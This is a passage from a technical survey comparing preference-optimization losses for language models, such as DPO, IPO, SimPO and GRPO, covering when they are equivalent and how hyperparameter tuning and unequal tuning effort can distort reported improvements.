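- Same formula: renaming or rescaling the settings turns one loss into the other.
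- Same optimal policy: with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any policy, both losses reach their minimum at the same policy.
- Same ranking: at their minima, both losses put the responses to a prompt in the same order of score, though the scores may differ in size.
- Same trained model: real training runs, which use limited data and stop early, produce models that behave alike.

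Two losses with the same formula have the same optimal policy. If two losses score responses in the same way and have the same optimal policy, they also rank responses the same way. The reverse doesn't hold in either case, because different formulas can share an optimal policy and different optimal policies can give the same ranking. Losses that match in any of these ways can still produce different trained models, because training also depends on the optimizer, the settings and the stopping point.

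Two printed versions of IPO, (h − 1/(2τ))² and (βh − 1)², are the same loss up to a constant factor. The second equals β²(h − 1/β)², which is β² times the first when β = 2τ. No renaming of parameters makes DPO and IPO the same loss. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, which the reference policy makes equally likely, and 80% of people prefer A. DPO's average loss is lowest where σ(βh) = 0.8, which for β = 0.1 is h = 13.9. IPO's average loss for τ = 0.1 is 0.8(h − 5)² + 0.2(h + 5)², which is lowest at h = 3. The optimal policy therefore favors A by a factor of about a million under DPO and 20 under IPO. Lowering τ to 0.0216 would make the two optima coincide for this pair, but a pair on which 95% of people agree would need τ = 0.0153, so no single τ works for both.

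### Four frameworks and what they absorb

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived IPO from a more general objective, which they call ΨPO:

maximize E[Ψ(p(y beats y'))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy and y' from the fixed source that supplied the training responses. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. The optimal policy is again the reference policy reweighted by exp(g(y)/τ), where g(y) is the average of Ψ(p(y beats y')) over the opponents y'. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, g(y) is the response's average win rate and the objective is IPO's. If Ψ converts the probability to log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, g(y) is the reward minus a constant, so the optimal policy is the one that DPO and RLHF share.

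DPO and ΨPO with log-odds can rank responses differently when preferences don't fit Bradley-Terry. Suppose A beats B 40% of the time and C 99% of the time, while B beats C 85% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the 40% and 85% figures would give A a 79% chance against C, so no set of rewards fits all three. A's log-odds of beating the other two add up to 4.2 and B's to 2.1, so ΨPO with log-odds ranks A first. DPO ranks B first. At the minimum of DPO's loss, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over evenly sampled opponents, must equal its observed one, and B's average is 72.5% against A's 69.5%. IPO ranks by the same averages, so it gives the same order as DPO. IPO's optimal policy has an explicit formula, whereas DPO's generally does not, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) points out.

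Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, generalize the loss instead of the objective. Their family, GPO, consists of the losses f(βh) with an f that is convex and slopes downward at zero, as it does in DPO, IPO and SLiC's hinge. Textbooks on classification contain many more functions of this kind, and the paper lists three that had no counterpart among preference losses: the exponential e^(−z), the truncated square max(0, 1 − z)² and the Savage loss 1/(1 + e^z)². (The Savage loss always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't be convex. It fits the formula but not the stated condition.)

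By the equivalence theorem in that paper, minimizing f(βh) gives the same optimal policy as fitting a reward model with f and then solving the RLHF objective exactly for that reward. The theorem matches each loss to its own version of RLHF, but it does not show that DPO and IPO are equivalent. In a small example in the paper, one of three responses always beats the other two. At β = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses drove the policy toward always choosing the winner, while the squared, truncated and hinge losses kept it closer to the reference.

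GPO and ΨPO are easy to confuse. Raheja and Pochhi's survey
 prints GPO's formula, but calls it ΨPO and credits it to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. Ψ acts on the probability that people prefer a response, while GPO's f acts on the model's gap, so IPO corresponds to the identity function in ΨPO and a square in GPO. Raheja and Pochhi also present KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO as special cases, although their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC. KTO doesn't need pairs and SimPO has no reference policy, so neither fits the formula.

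Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) adds information about how much better the preferred response is. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, take a separate reward model r* and minimize

D[ βh ‖ η · (r*(y_w) − r*(y_l)) ]

where η sets the scale and D measures the distance between the policy's scaled gap and the target gap. One choice of D converts both gaps into win probabilities and takes the KL divergence between them. An infinite target then gives DPO, and a target of ln 9, about 2.2, gives cDPO with 10% label smoothing. With a squared distance, a target of ½ gives IPO. DPO and IPO therefore differ in two respects, the distance and the target, and a comparison between them cannot tell which one matters.

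RPO also covers RLOO, because a squared distance that compares each response with the mean of the others has the same gradient as RLOO when the responses come from the current policy. SimPO fits less well, since Sun and colleagues include it only without its margin and with a reference whose log-probability is proportional to length, which they acknowledge is not a valid probability distribution. The result still differs from SimPO, because such a reference subtracts an amount for every token, whereas SimPO divides by the number of tokens.

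The KL and squared-distance versions of RPO have the same optimal policy when they use equal β and η, because both distances reach zero when the policy's scaled gap equals the target. They still produced different trained models. Sun and colleagues tuned the two losses separately on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the same reward model to label the data and to judge the results. The KL version beat the SFT model on 69.1% of test prompts, and the squared version beat it on 63.3%. DPO and SimPO, which have different optimal policies, beat it on 70.5% and 71.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

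*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the most permissive framework, using proper losses. A loss for probability forecasts is proper if stating the true probability minimizes the average loss. DPO combines one proper loss, the log loss, with the Bradley-Terry curve, σ. The main theorem shows that, for any loss that strictly falls as the gap grows and any strictly increasing curve from gaps to probabilities, some proper loss combines with the curve to produce the given loss. The loss doesn't have to be convex. The framework also covers SimPO's margin and two ways of handling length. One measure of divergence gives SimPO's average per token, and another gives an additive length term like R-DPO's.

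The theorem doesn't cover IPO's squared loss, because that loss rises again beyond its target. The paper's table lists a different loss under IPO, a one-sided version that stays flat beyond the target.

The theorem establishes that a loss is compatible with a model of human choice, which is weaker than any of the four relations. Suppose someone interprets DPO's scaled gaps with a normal curve instead of σ. On the pair where 80% prefer A, training still aims for βh = 1.39, which the normal curve turns into 92% instead of 80%. The proper loss in the theorem can use different functions for the two outcomes of a comparison, but training on pairs applies one of them to both, so it no longer guarantees true probabilities. The theorem does undermine justifying a new loss by the choice model behind it, since almost any decreasing loss is compatible with almost any such model.

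### Matching β between DPO and IPO

DPO and IPO nearly coincide at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference and h = 0. For small z, log(1 + e^(−z)) is approximately log 2 − z/2 + z²/8. Putting z = βh and completing the square gives

−log σ(βh) ≈ (β²/8) · (h − 2/β)² + log 2 − ½

Apart from the constants, this is IPO with a target gap of 2/β. IPO's target is 1/(2τ), so the two agree when τ = β/4. DPO at β = 0.1 therefore starts out like IPO at τ = 0.025, which has a target gap of 20. IPO at τ = 0.1 has a target gap of only 5, so running both losses at 0.1 compares quite different strengths of regularization.

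The matching value depends on how the paper writes IPO. Tang and colleagues write it as (βh − 1)², which makes the matching value β/2, or 0.05 when β is 0.1. For other link functions, they multiply β by f''(0)/|f'(0)|, which is ½ for the logistic and Savage losses and 1 for the exponential. The hinge is a straight line near zero, so the expansion gives no target for it.

The factor β²/8 also affects training. At β = 0.1 it is 1/800, so IPO's first gradient is 800 times as large as DPO's. With plain gradient descent, IPO would need a learning rate 800 times smaller to take the same first step, but AdamW removes most of the difference.

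The match gets worse as the gap widens. For β = 0.1:

| Gap h | βh | DPO loss | Matched quadratic | Slope of DPO loss | Slope of quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.554 | −0.043 | −0.043 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.318 | −0.027 | −0.025 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.193 | −0.012 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.318 | −0.005 | +0.025 |

The approximation omits the higher terms of the series, beginning with −z⁴/192, which matter once βh exceeds about 1. The logistic curve flattens while the quadratic turns upward. The matched IPO loss reaches its minimum at a gap of 20, where DPO still has about a quarter of its initial slope, and at 30 the two slopes have opposite signs. The gap of 29 needed for a 95% chance is well outside the range where the losses match. The same limit applies to the optimal policies. The values of τ that made them coincide,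 0.0216 for 80% agreement and 0.0153 for 95%, approach 0.025 only as agreement falls toward 50% and the optimal gap shrinks.

The quadratic term in the expansion keeps the policy near the reference by penalizing h² on the responses in the dataset, whereas RLHF's KL penalty applies to responses that the policy generates. Tang and colleagues prove that the gradient of the KL penalty equals the gradient of ½h² averaged over pairs from the policy. They also construct an example in which gradient descent on the offline penalty does not reduce the KL divergence.

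Tang and colleagues then trained small T5 models on text summarization using each of the six link functions over a wide range of β, and judged the summaries with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The losses reached similar peak win rates at similar KL divergences from the starting model. The squared and truncated losses peaked at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. In this experiment, the six losses produced models of about the same quality when each used its own best β, even though their formulas and optimal policies differ.

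### An algorithm for deciding equivalence

The frameworks place losses in a common family without deciding which members are equivalent. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, proposes an algorithm called Opal for that decision. It starts from a score for each response, takes the difference between the two scores as the margin, and describes a loss as a sequence of three operations:

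- Add[φ] adds φ(y_w) − φ(y_l) to the margin. DPO's reference term and R-DPO's length penalty are examples.
- Reweight[ω] multiplies the margin by a weight, such as β.
- Link[g] applies a function to the margin, such as the logistic loss.

Opal can reduce a loss to a standard form if the loss meets three conditions. Every added term must be a difference between scores of single responses. Every weight must depend only on the prompt, not on the particular pair. Every link must be strictly monotone, meaning that it always rises or always falls. A loss fails the first condition if it puts a ahead of b by 2 and b ahead of c by 3 but does not put a ahead of c by 5.

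For a loss that passes, Opal merges operations of the same kind, shifts the scores so that they average zero, and hashes the result into a short fingerprint. Losses with the same fingerprint count as equivalent. For a loss that fails, Opal gives a witness, which is a numerical counterexample that anyone can check by hand.

Gaikwad applied Opal to 33 methods, some of them older losses for ranking search results. Of these, 25 reduced to 14 standard forms. Ten methods share DPO's form, including cDPO, rDPO, SPPO and Nash-MD (the last two derive their updates from a game between policies). SimPO and ORPO share another form, as do IPO and an online relative, IPO-MD. The remaining 11 each have their own form.

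At most five of the other eight methods are provably irreducible, although the table lists all eight as irreducible and the introduction calls them provably so. Opal finds that GRPO, RLOO, KTO, WPO and BCO violate the condition on weights. The conditions don't apply to PPO, ReMax and RTO, because these methods have no single margin between whole responses, and Gaikwad explains later in the paper that they are outside the framework's scope. Opal therefore offers no proof that these three differ from DPO or from one another.

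### Testing the verdicts

Gaikwad defines equivalence as agreement on preference orderings and optimal decisions, which is the same-ranking relation. Elsewhere the paper describes equivalent methods as algebraically identical and as sharing a global optimum. These standards group methods differently. By ranking alone, IPO belongs with DPO because both score a response by its log-ratio. Opal separates them because its fingerprint includes the link function. But if the link function counts, cDPO can't belong with DPO.

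With unanimous labels and 10% smoothing, cDPO has a target scaled gap of ln 9, whereas DPO has no finite target. At a scaled gap of βh = 3, the slope with respect to that gap is −0.047 for DPO and +0.053 for cDPO, so DPO widens the gap and cDPO narrows it. This contradicts a proposition in the paper's appendix that the gradients of equivalent losses always have the same sign. cDPO does amount to DPO on a dataset in which 10% of the labels for every pair have been reversed. The two losses agree on ranking because the smoothing doesn't change which response is ahead.

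cDPO's loss also turns upward beyond its minimum, as IPO's does, and neither is monotone. A strict application of Opal's third condition would exclude both.

In the case of SPPO, Gaikwad writes the margin "after simplification" in a form identical to DPO's. The loss in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) is a squared error for each response separately. For a pair it comes to

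L_SPPO = (s_w − η(P_w − ½))² + (s_l − η(P_l − ½))²

where s is the log-ratio against the previous round's policy, and P is the estimated probability that the response beats one from that policy. *S-SPPO* (2026), which builds on the method, likewise describes the win rate as a target for regression and contrasts this with maximizing a margin between two responses. Take η = 10, with P equal to 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one, so that the targets are +5 and −5. Log-ratios of +2 and −1 give a loss of 25, and log-ratios of −1 and −4, which have the same DPO loss, give 37.

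The optimal policy for a round of SPPO weights the previous policy by exp(ηP). This is IPO's optimal policy with τ = 1/η when the previous policy is both the reference and the source of opponents. By that standard, SPPO belongs in IPO's group instead of DPO's. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that Nash-MD is equivalent to an online version of IPO, which puts it in the same group.

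A numerical example shows that SimPO and ORPO are different losses. Let the length-normalized probabilities of the two responses be 0.5 and 0.4. SimPO compares their logarithms, which differ by 0.22, while ORPO compares their log-odds, which differ by 0.41. A larger β for SimPO could make up for the gap in this pair. But for probabilities of 0.2 and 0.16, SimPO's difference is still 0.22 while ORPO's is 0.27, so no single β works for both pairs. ORPO also has an SFT term, which depends only on the preferred response, not on any margin. Zhou and colleagues give ORPO a separate loss in their own classification. Both scores rise with probability, so SimPO and ORPO rank responses the same way.

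Opal's groupings are therefore more accurate as statements about ranking than about formulas or optimal policies. Gaikwad cautions that equivalent losses can have different gradients and converge to different models, but still advises practitioners to choose among them by numerical stability and not to expect different final performance. A shared ranking doesn't justify that advice. In the opening example, DPO and IPO ranked A and B the same way, but their preferences for A differed by a factor of about 50,000.

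### Whether GRPO is secretly DPO

In 2025, Wu, Ma and colleagues published *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, but Gaikwad presents a proof that GRPO is fundamentally different from DPO.

*It Takes Two* starts from the finding, summarized in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, that GRPO with two answers per question matches GRPO with sixteen. If one of the two answers is right and the other wrong, their normalized advantages are +1 and −1. Training then raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong one, as DPO does with a preference pair.

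*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) extends the comparison to larger groups with a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1, leaving out the clipping that limits GRPO's updates. Suppose m of the K answers are right and n are wrong. A right answer's advantage is √(n/m) and a wrong one's is −√(m/n). Substituting these into GRPO's update gives

(√(mn)/K) · [ average of ∇log π over right answers − average of ∇log π over wrong answers ]

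This is a weighted sum over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and each pair contributes the same difference of gradients as in DPO. According to the theorem, the two methods are therefore equivalent up to positive weights. But the weights are a large part of any method. DPO's weight, βσ(−βh), shrinks as the policy learns a pair, whereas GRPO's depends on how many answers in the group were right. Every GPO loss that keeps falling as the gap grows also has DPO's gradient up to a positive weight, so this kind of equivalence would also make DPO equivalent to the exponential loss.

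Gaikwad's counterexample concerns the weights. Four answers a, b, c and d have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only a and b, their advantages are +1 and −1, a difference of 2. If it contains all four, the difference falls to about 0.9, because the wider spread of rewards increases the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. In DPO, the margin between two responses doesn't depend on what else is in the batch.

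Both results are correct, and they don't conflict. The theorem shows that GRPO always pushes right answers up relative to wrong ones, while the counterexample shows that the size of the push depends on the group. This is true even when rewards are only 0 or 1. The advantages GRPO assigns to a right and a wrong answer differ by 2 in a group of two, and by 2.31 in a group with one right answer and three wrong ones. GRPO and DPO therefore push in the same direction but have different formulas. They also learn from different data, since GRPO is online.

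The counterexample changes the group's size as well as its members, but the result for GRPO doesn't depend on the change in size. With four answers in both cases, raising d's reward from −0.2 to 0.5 increases the difference between the advantages of a and b from 0.9 to about 1.6. Opal makes the same claim about RLOO, but there it is wrong. RLOO doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so the difference between two advantages is K/(K − 1) times the difference between their rewards, whatever the other answers are. K is the group size, which a training run normally keeps fixed. Dr. GRPO also omits the division, so the difference between two of its advantages doesn't depend on the other answers either.

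*It Takes Two* makes its strongest case about trained models, where training with two answers per question can work as well as training with sixteen. According to the *Guide*, using two works best when the model answers between 30% and 70% of questions correctly. A question contributes nothing to training if both answers are right or both are wrong. At a success rate of 50%, a pair contains one right and one wrong answer half the time. At 10%, this happens only 18% of the time, while a group of sixteen contains both right and wrong answers 81% of the time.

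## How much tuning alone can change a result

Losses with different formulas can produce models of similar quality. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, six link functions did so once each had its own best β. Changing the settings of a single loss can also make a larger difference than the improvement over DPO reported for most variants. A published improvement may therefore come from the new loss, or from better settings for the new loss than for DPO.

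According to its abstract, reproduced in *CPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a training program, SimPO beats DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Results are also commonly given as Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, in which a lead of d points implies a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The Elo equivalent of a gain in win rate depends on the starting rate. A 6.4-point rise equals about 45 Elo from 46.8% to 53.2%, and about 75 from 15% to 21.4%.

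### DPO compared with itself

Mahadik and colleagues kept the DPO loss fixed and varied only the learning rate and β. In their main experiment, they trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using SFT and then one pass of DPO over 258,622 preference pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a public dataset from the Olmo project. They tried the same nine settings on every model, combining learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6 with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They added more settings where these seemed useful for a particular model, for a total of 70 across the five models. Repeating the shared grid on three Llama models, and on the Qwen3 models with UltraFeedback as the training data, brought the total to 142. The work took 11,849 H100 hours, with 8,454 for training and 3,395 for evaluation.

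They scored every model on eleven benchmarks. Four use a language model as judge: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating from comparisons with models in the Chatbot Arena pool. The other seven are scored against fixed answers or rules and cover science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and following formatting instructions. To combine benchmarks with different scales, they converted each score to standard deviations from the mean and averaged the results.

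For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo, which implies that the best would beat the worst 84.5% of the time. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was 176 Elo, or a 73.3% chance of winning. The worst settings made the model worse than the SFT model it started from, so someone who had tried only those settings would have concluded that DPO does harm.

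The 295 Elo points separate the best and worst of 16 settings in a grid where the learning rate and β each vary by a factor of eight. A competent researcher would seldom choose the worst setting, so a typical carelessly tuned baseline loses less than that. But even a quarter of the gap is about 74 Elo, as much as the higher estimate of SimPO's best AlpacaEval gain when converted to Elo.

Since each setting had only one training run, some of the spread must be due to chance. If all 16 settings were equally good and the ratings differed only through normally distributed noise, the highest and lowest would be about 3.5 standard deviations apart on average. A spread of 295 would then require a standard deviation of about 84 Elo between identical runs, nearly half of DPO's gain over SFT. Noise that large is unlikely, so most of the spread is probably due to the settings. Smaller differences within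 the grid are much less certain.

### Settings that do not transfer

A researcher who wants to avoid tuning can borrow settings from an earlier paper. To find out what this costs, Mahadik and colleagues took the best setting on one dataset and applied it to the other. They measured the loss as normalized regret:

regret = (best score − score of the chosen setting) / (best score − worst score)

The regret is 0 for the best of the nine shared settings and 1 for the worst. The scores here average all eleven benchmarks.

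| Model size | Best on Dolci (learning rate, β) | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci setting on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback setting on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

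At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best settings for the two datasets are in opposite corners of the grid, and each is the worst of the nine for the other dataset. Regret is scaled by the spread at each size, so a regret of 1 can correspond to a large or small loss in points. Still, borrowing the other dataset's best settings was worse, on average, than picking one of the nine at random.

The datasets also differ in training length. The UltraFeedback runs used 60,000 pairs and took 469 steps, compared with 2,031 steps for Dolci, and a shorter run may need a higher learning rate to make the same progress. The best settings also lie on the edges of the grid, so the true optima may be outside it. The main grids do not include DPO's usual default, β = 0.1. On UltraFeedback, four of the five models did best with the highest β tested, so 0.1 might have done better still.

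Reusing a setting chosen on a smaller model is no safer. The setting chosen on the 1.7B-parameter model had a regret of 0.997 on the 4B model, the next size up, although the one chosen on the 0.6B model had a regret of only 0.29 on the 8B model. On the chat benchmarks, the nine settings ranked similarly for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, and similarly among the three larger models, but every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72. The rankings for Llama models also did not match those for Qwen3 models of similar size, except at the smallest scale.

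Lambert blames the learning rate for part of DPO's slow start. In *RLHF progress*, an Interconnects newsletter post about scaling DPO to 70 billion parameters, he suspected that something about UltraFeedback also helped DPO. A baseline can therefore be badly handicapped by settings borrowed from a respectable paper, even if they worked well there.

### The choice of score to tune on

Tuning requires a score for comparing settings, and the one that takes the least compute is the validation loss, which is the DPO loss on pairs held out of the training data. Mahadik and colleagues found that choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, 0.50 on the fixed-answer benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat. Across all sizes, the rank correlation between low loss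 and high scores was between 0.10 and 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none.

One reason could be that loss values at different β are not comparable. But ranking the learning rates separately for each β did not fix the problem, as the correlation with overall quality then ranged from −0.67 at the smallest model size to 0.67 at the largest. Another measure is how often the trained model ranks the training pairs correctly, which doesn't change when β only rescales the gap. It predicted quality almost perfectly for the two smallest models but hardly at all for the three larger ones.

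The evidence against choosing settings by validation loss is weaker for fixed-answer benchmarks. In preliminary experiments, which used a different SFT recipe and searched a wider range of settings, the setting with the lowest loss had an average regret of only 0.16 on those benchmarks and was the best available at 4 and 14 billion parameters. Its regret on the chat benchmarks was 0.39. Validation loss did poorly on chat benchmarks in both sets of experiments, and most papers on DPO variants lead with those benchmarks.

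The best settings also depend on the benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best learning rate was 4e-7 for chat and 4e-6, ten times higher, for the fixed-answer tests. DPO could therefore look poor only because a paper tuned it on one kind of test and reported results on the other. The chat benchmarks usually ranked settings similarly, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 for the five Qwen3 models. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was an exception. For that model, AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with each of the other three chat tests, although those three correlated strongly with one another.

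Replacing the judge model made less difference. When Qwen3-Next and Gemma 4 judged the same answers, their chat rankings correlated at 0.90 or higher for every Qwen3 model except the smallest, where the correlation was −0.27. The judges may still share a bias, such as one toward long answers. The result for the smallest model suggests that very small models are poor stand-ins for larger ones when used to save compute in tuning.

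The study's main limitation here is that it covers only DPO, so it doesn't directly show whether tuning changes SimPO's or KTO's results more or less than DPO's. It also uses only two preference datasets, too few to show how common such complete reversals are.

### Why the same β is not the same treatment

To control for tuning, it is sensible to give every method the same batch size or number of training steps, but giving them the same β is close to meaningless because β multiplies different quantities in different losses. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used open-source training library, states that β is the reciprocal of the margin in the hinge loss and the reciprocal of the target gap in IPO. TRL's version of IPO also averages log-probabilities over tokens, whereas its DPO sums them.

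The table shows what β = 0.1 means in four losses. The last column converts each gap to a total over the response, assuming both responses have 200 tokens.

| Loss | What β = 0.1 sets | Gap over 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | A 95% chance for the preferred response at a summed gap of 29 | 29 |
| Hinge | Zero gradient beyond a summed gap of 10 | 10 |
| IPO in TRL | A target gap of 10 per token | 2,000 |
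| SimPO with γ = 0.5 | An even chance at a gap of 5 per token | 1,000 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because SimPO measures its gap without a reference policy and DPO has no finite target. Still, values ranging from 10 to 2,000 can hardly represent the same strength of training.

SimPO shows the problem most clearly. Its loss is −log σ(βa − γ), where a is the preferred response's lead over the rejected one in average log-probability per token. The expression inside σ is zero when a = γ/β, so this ratio acts as a soft target for a. The loss keeps falling beyond the target, but the gradient shrinks as a grows past it. The target is 0.5 when β = 2 and γ = 1, but 5 when β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5.

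A lead of 0.5 means that the tokens of the preferred response are, on a geometric average, 1.65 times as likely as those of the rejected one, and a lead of 5 means 148 times as likely. In the earlier example, the average log-probabilities were −1.2 for the preferred response and −1.5 for the rejected one, a lead of 0.3. If the preferred response stays at −1.2, the rejected response must fall to −1.7 for a lead of 0.5, and to −6.2 for a lead of 5. Its typical token would then have a probability of 0.18 in the first case and 0.002 in the second. A model that assigns probabilities as low as 0.002 to the typical token of ordinary fluent text has probably lost much of its ability to model the language.

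In practice training would end long before that, and the loss would behave differently all the way. SimPO's gradient is β times a weight, σ(γ − βa), which, like DPO's, should shrink as the model learns a pair:

| Lead per token, a | Weight with β = 2, γ = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| 0.3 | 0.599 | 0.615 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.574 |

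With β = 2, the weight falls by a factor of about 15 over this range, but with β = 0.1 it hardly changes, so the loss pushes a pair with a lead of 2 nearly as hard as one with no lead. At a lead of 0.3, the gradient is about 19 times smaller with β = 0.1, although an optimizer such as AdamW compensates for most of this difference.

A comparison that fixes β at 0.1 for every method therefore gives DPO its usual default and SimPO a twentieth of the lowest value that Meng and colleagues recommend. Fixing β at 2 would handicap DPO instead. Its loss would give the preferred response a 95% chance of winning at a summed gap of only 1.5, when the ratio between the two responses' probabilities had risen by a factor of 4.4, a tiny change for responses of several hundred tokens. Defenders of the variants can fairly use this argument too, since a variant may fail in somebody else's comparison because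 it ran with DPO's β.

A fairer control searches a range of values suited to each loss's formula and gives each loss the same amount of search. Researchers must still judge how many runs that means for each loss, because the losses have different numbers of settings. At one learning rate, nine runs can cover nine values of β for DPO, but only three values of β combined with three of γ for SimPO. An equal number of runs therefore favors DPO, while giving SimPO more runs gives it more chances to get a good result by luck.

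### An early comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO

In 2024 Hugging Face, which maintains TRL, compared DPO, IPO and KTO in *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, tuning β for each. It trained two models with 7 billion parameters, Zephyr's SFT model on UltraFeedback and OpenHermes 2.5 on pairs derived from the OpenOrca dataset. It ran each loss on each model with ten values of β (0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1), for a total of 60 runs. All the runs used the same training script, and for each model only the loss and β changed.

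This was a better control than a single shared β, and each loss had the same number of tries. Others could also check the comparison, because the company published models and data from the OpenHermes runs in a collection called *comparing dpo with ipo and kto*. Still, two features of the design limit what readers can conclude from it.

The learning rate stayed fixed, although the best β may depend on it, which is why Mahadik and colleagues advise searching the two together. Nine of the ten β values were within a factor of nine of one another, and none was between 0.01 and 0.1, the range the later study explored. The two studies' main grids share only one value of β, 0.01, which Hugging Face added because such a small value had worked well in some configurations.

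Identical values of β also test the losses under different conditions, and for IPO those conditions depended on whether the code summed or averaged log-probabilities over tokens. The published IPO formula contains the probabilities of whole responses, so a programmer who follows it literally will use sums. The TRL documentation instead specifies an average and attributes this to the IPO paper. If β is the reciprocal of the target gap, Hugging Face's ten values correspond to targets between 1.1 and 100. These are gaps over the whole response if the code uses sums, but gaps per token if it uses averages, which for 200-token responses means totals between 222 and 20,000. The two ranges do not overlap, so no β from the list could make one version match the other.

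*RLHF and alternatives*, a tutorial series from the data-labeling company Argilla, warned users that TRL already included IPO but that "due to a discrepancy" they had to install the development version to use it. A results table that lists "IPO" and a value of β doesn't show which version of the code produced the score. If that version sums where it should average, a poor score is evidence about the code and its β, but only weak evidence about the loss that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed.

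### Twenty tries against one

Tuning one method more than another can produce an apparent improvement even when every implementation is correct. Suppose that a new loss and DPO are equally good, and that a run of either scores 20% on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1.5 points. The researchers run DPO once, with its published settings. They run their own loss 20 times during development, trying changes that make no real difference, and report the best result.

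The single DPO run has an expected score of 20%. For the new loss, the expected score is that of the highest of 20 draws. If the errors are normal, the highest of n draws exceeds the mean by

n · ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

standard deviations on average, where φ is the normal density and Φ the probability of a draw below z. For n = 20 this comes to 1.87. The new loss therefore has an expected score of 22.8%, a lead of 2.8 points with nothing behind it. The probability that it appears to win is simpler to find. All 21 runs are interchangeable, so the highest score is equally likely to belong to any of them, and 20 of the 21 belong to the new loss. It wins 95% of the time.

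Tuning the baseline reduces the advantage quickly:

| Runs of DPO, against 20 of the new loss | Expected lead, in standard deviations | Lead if the standard deviation is 1.5 points | Chance that the new loss appears better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 2.8 | 95% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 2.0 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.1 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The assumed error of 1.5 points is realistic for AlpacaEval 2. If the judge output a win or loss on each of the 805 instructions, the sampling error would be 1.8 points at a win rate of 50% and 1.3 at 15%. The judge outputs probabilities instead, which lowers the error a little. Part of the error also cancels when models are compared, because they all answer the same instructions. Differences between training runs add to the error.

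In the search by Lu and colleagues, the best of the 100 or so losses GPT-4 proposed led the DPO baseline by 0.09 on MT-Bench. The two DPO models differed by 0.08, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.06 between runs, though two runs are very little to go on. The best of 100 equally good losses would exceed their average by 2.5 standard deviations, or about 0.14, so luck could account for the entire lead. In the Interconnects post, Lambert similarly remarked that the MT-Bench differences in Zephyr's own grid search were of a size people often regard as noise.

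A lead of 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 is harder to explain by luck. If the best of 20 runs is compared with a single run, random error would need a standard deviation of 3.4 points to produce an expected lead that large. But a search can also find settings that are actually better. Suppose the settings tried for the new loss vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each run still has a random error of 1.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 1.5²), about 3.4, and the best of 20 is expected to be 6.3 points above the average. If DPO is run once with a setting of average quality, the new loss has an expected lead of 6.3 points, of which 5.0 come from a better setting and 1.3 from luck.

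Repeating the winning run with new random seeds would remove the 1.3 points and leave the 5.0. The remaining 5 points are a real difference between the two trained models, and other laboratories could reproduce it. But they aren't evidence that the new loss is better, because the same search might have found 5 points for DPO. Only tuning DPO too can show whether the gain comes from the loss or the search. If DPO's published settings happen to suit the data and model, DPO starts above the average and the lead is smaller.

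All of this can happen in good faith. People who develop a loss run it many times, and each abandoned version counts as a tuning attempt, even if they don't think of it that way. The baseline usually works the first time with settings from another paper, so they have no reason to go back to it. Choosing the winner on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another removes the luck that comes from the prompts, but it doesn't fix a baseline with poor settings.

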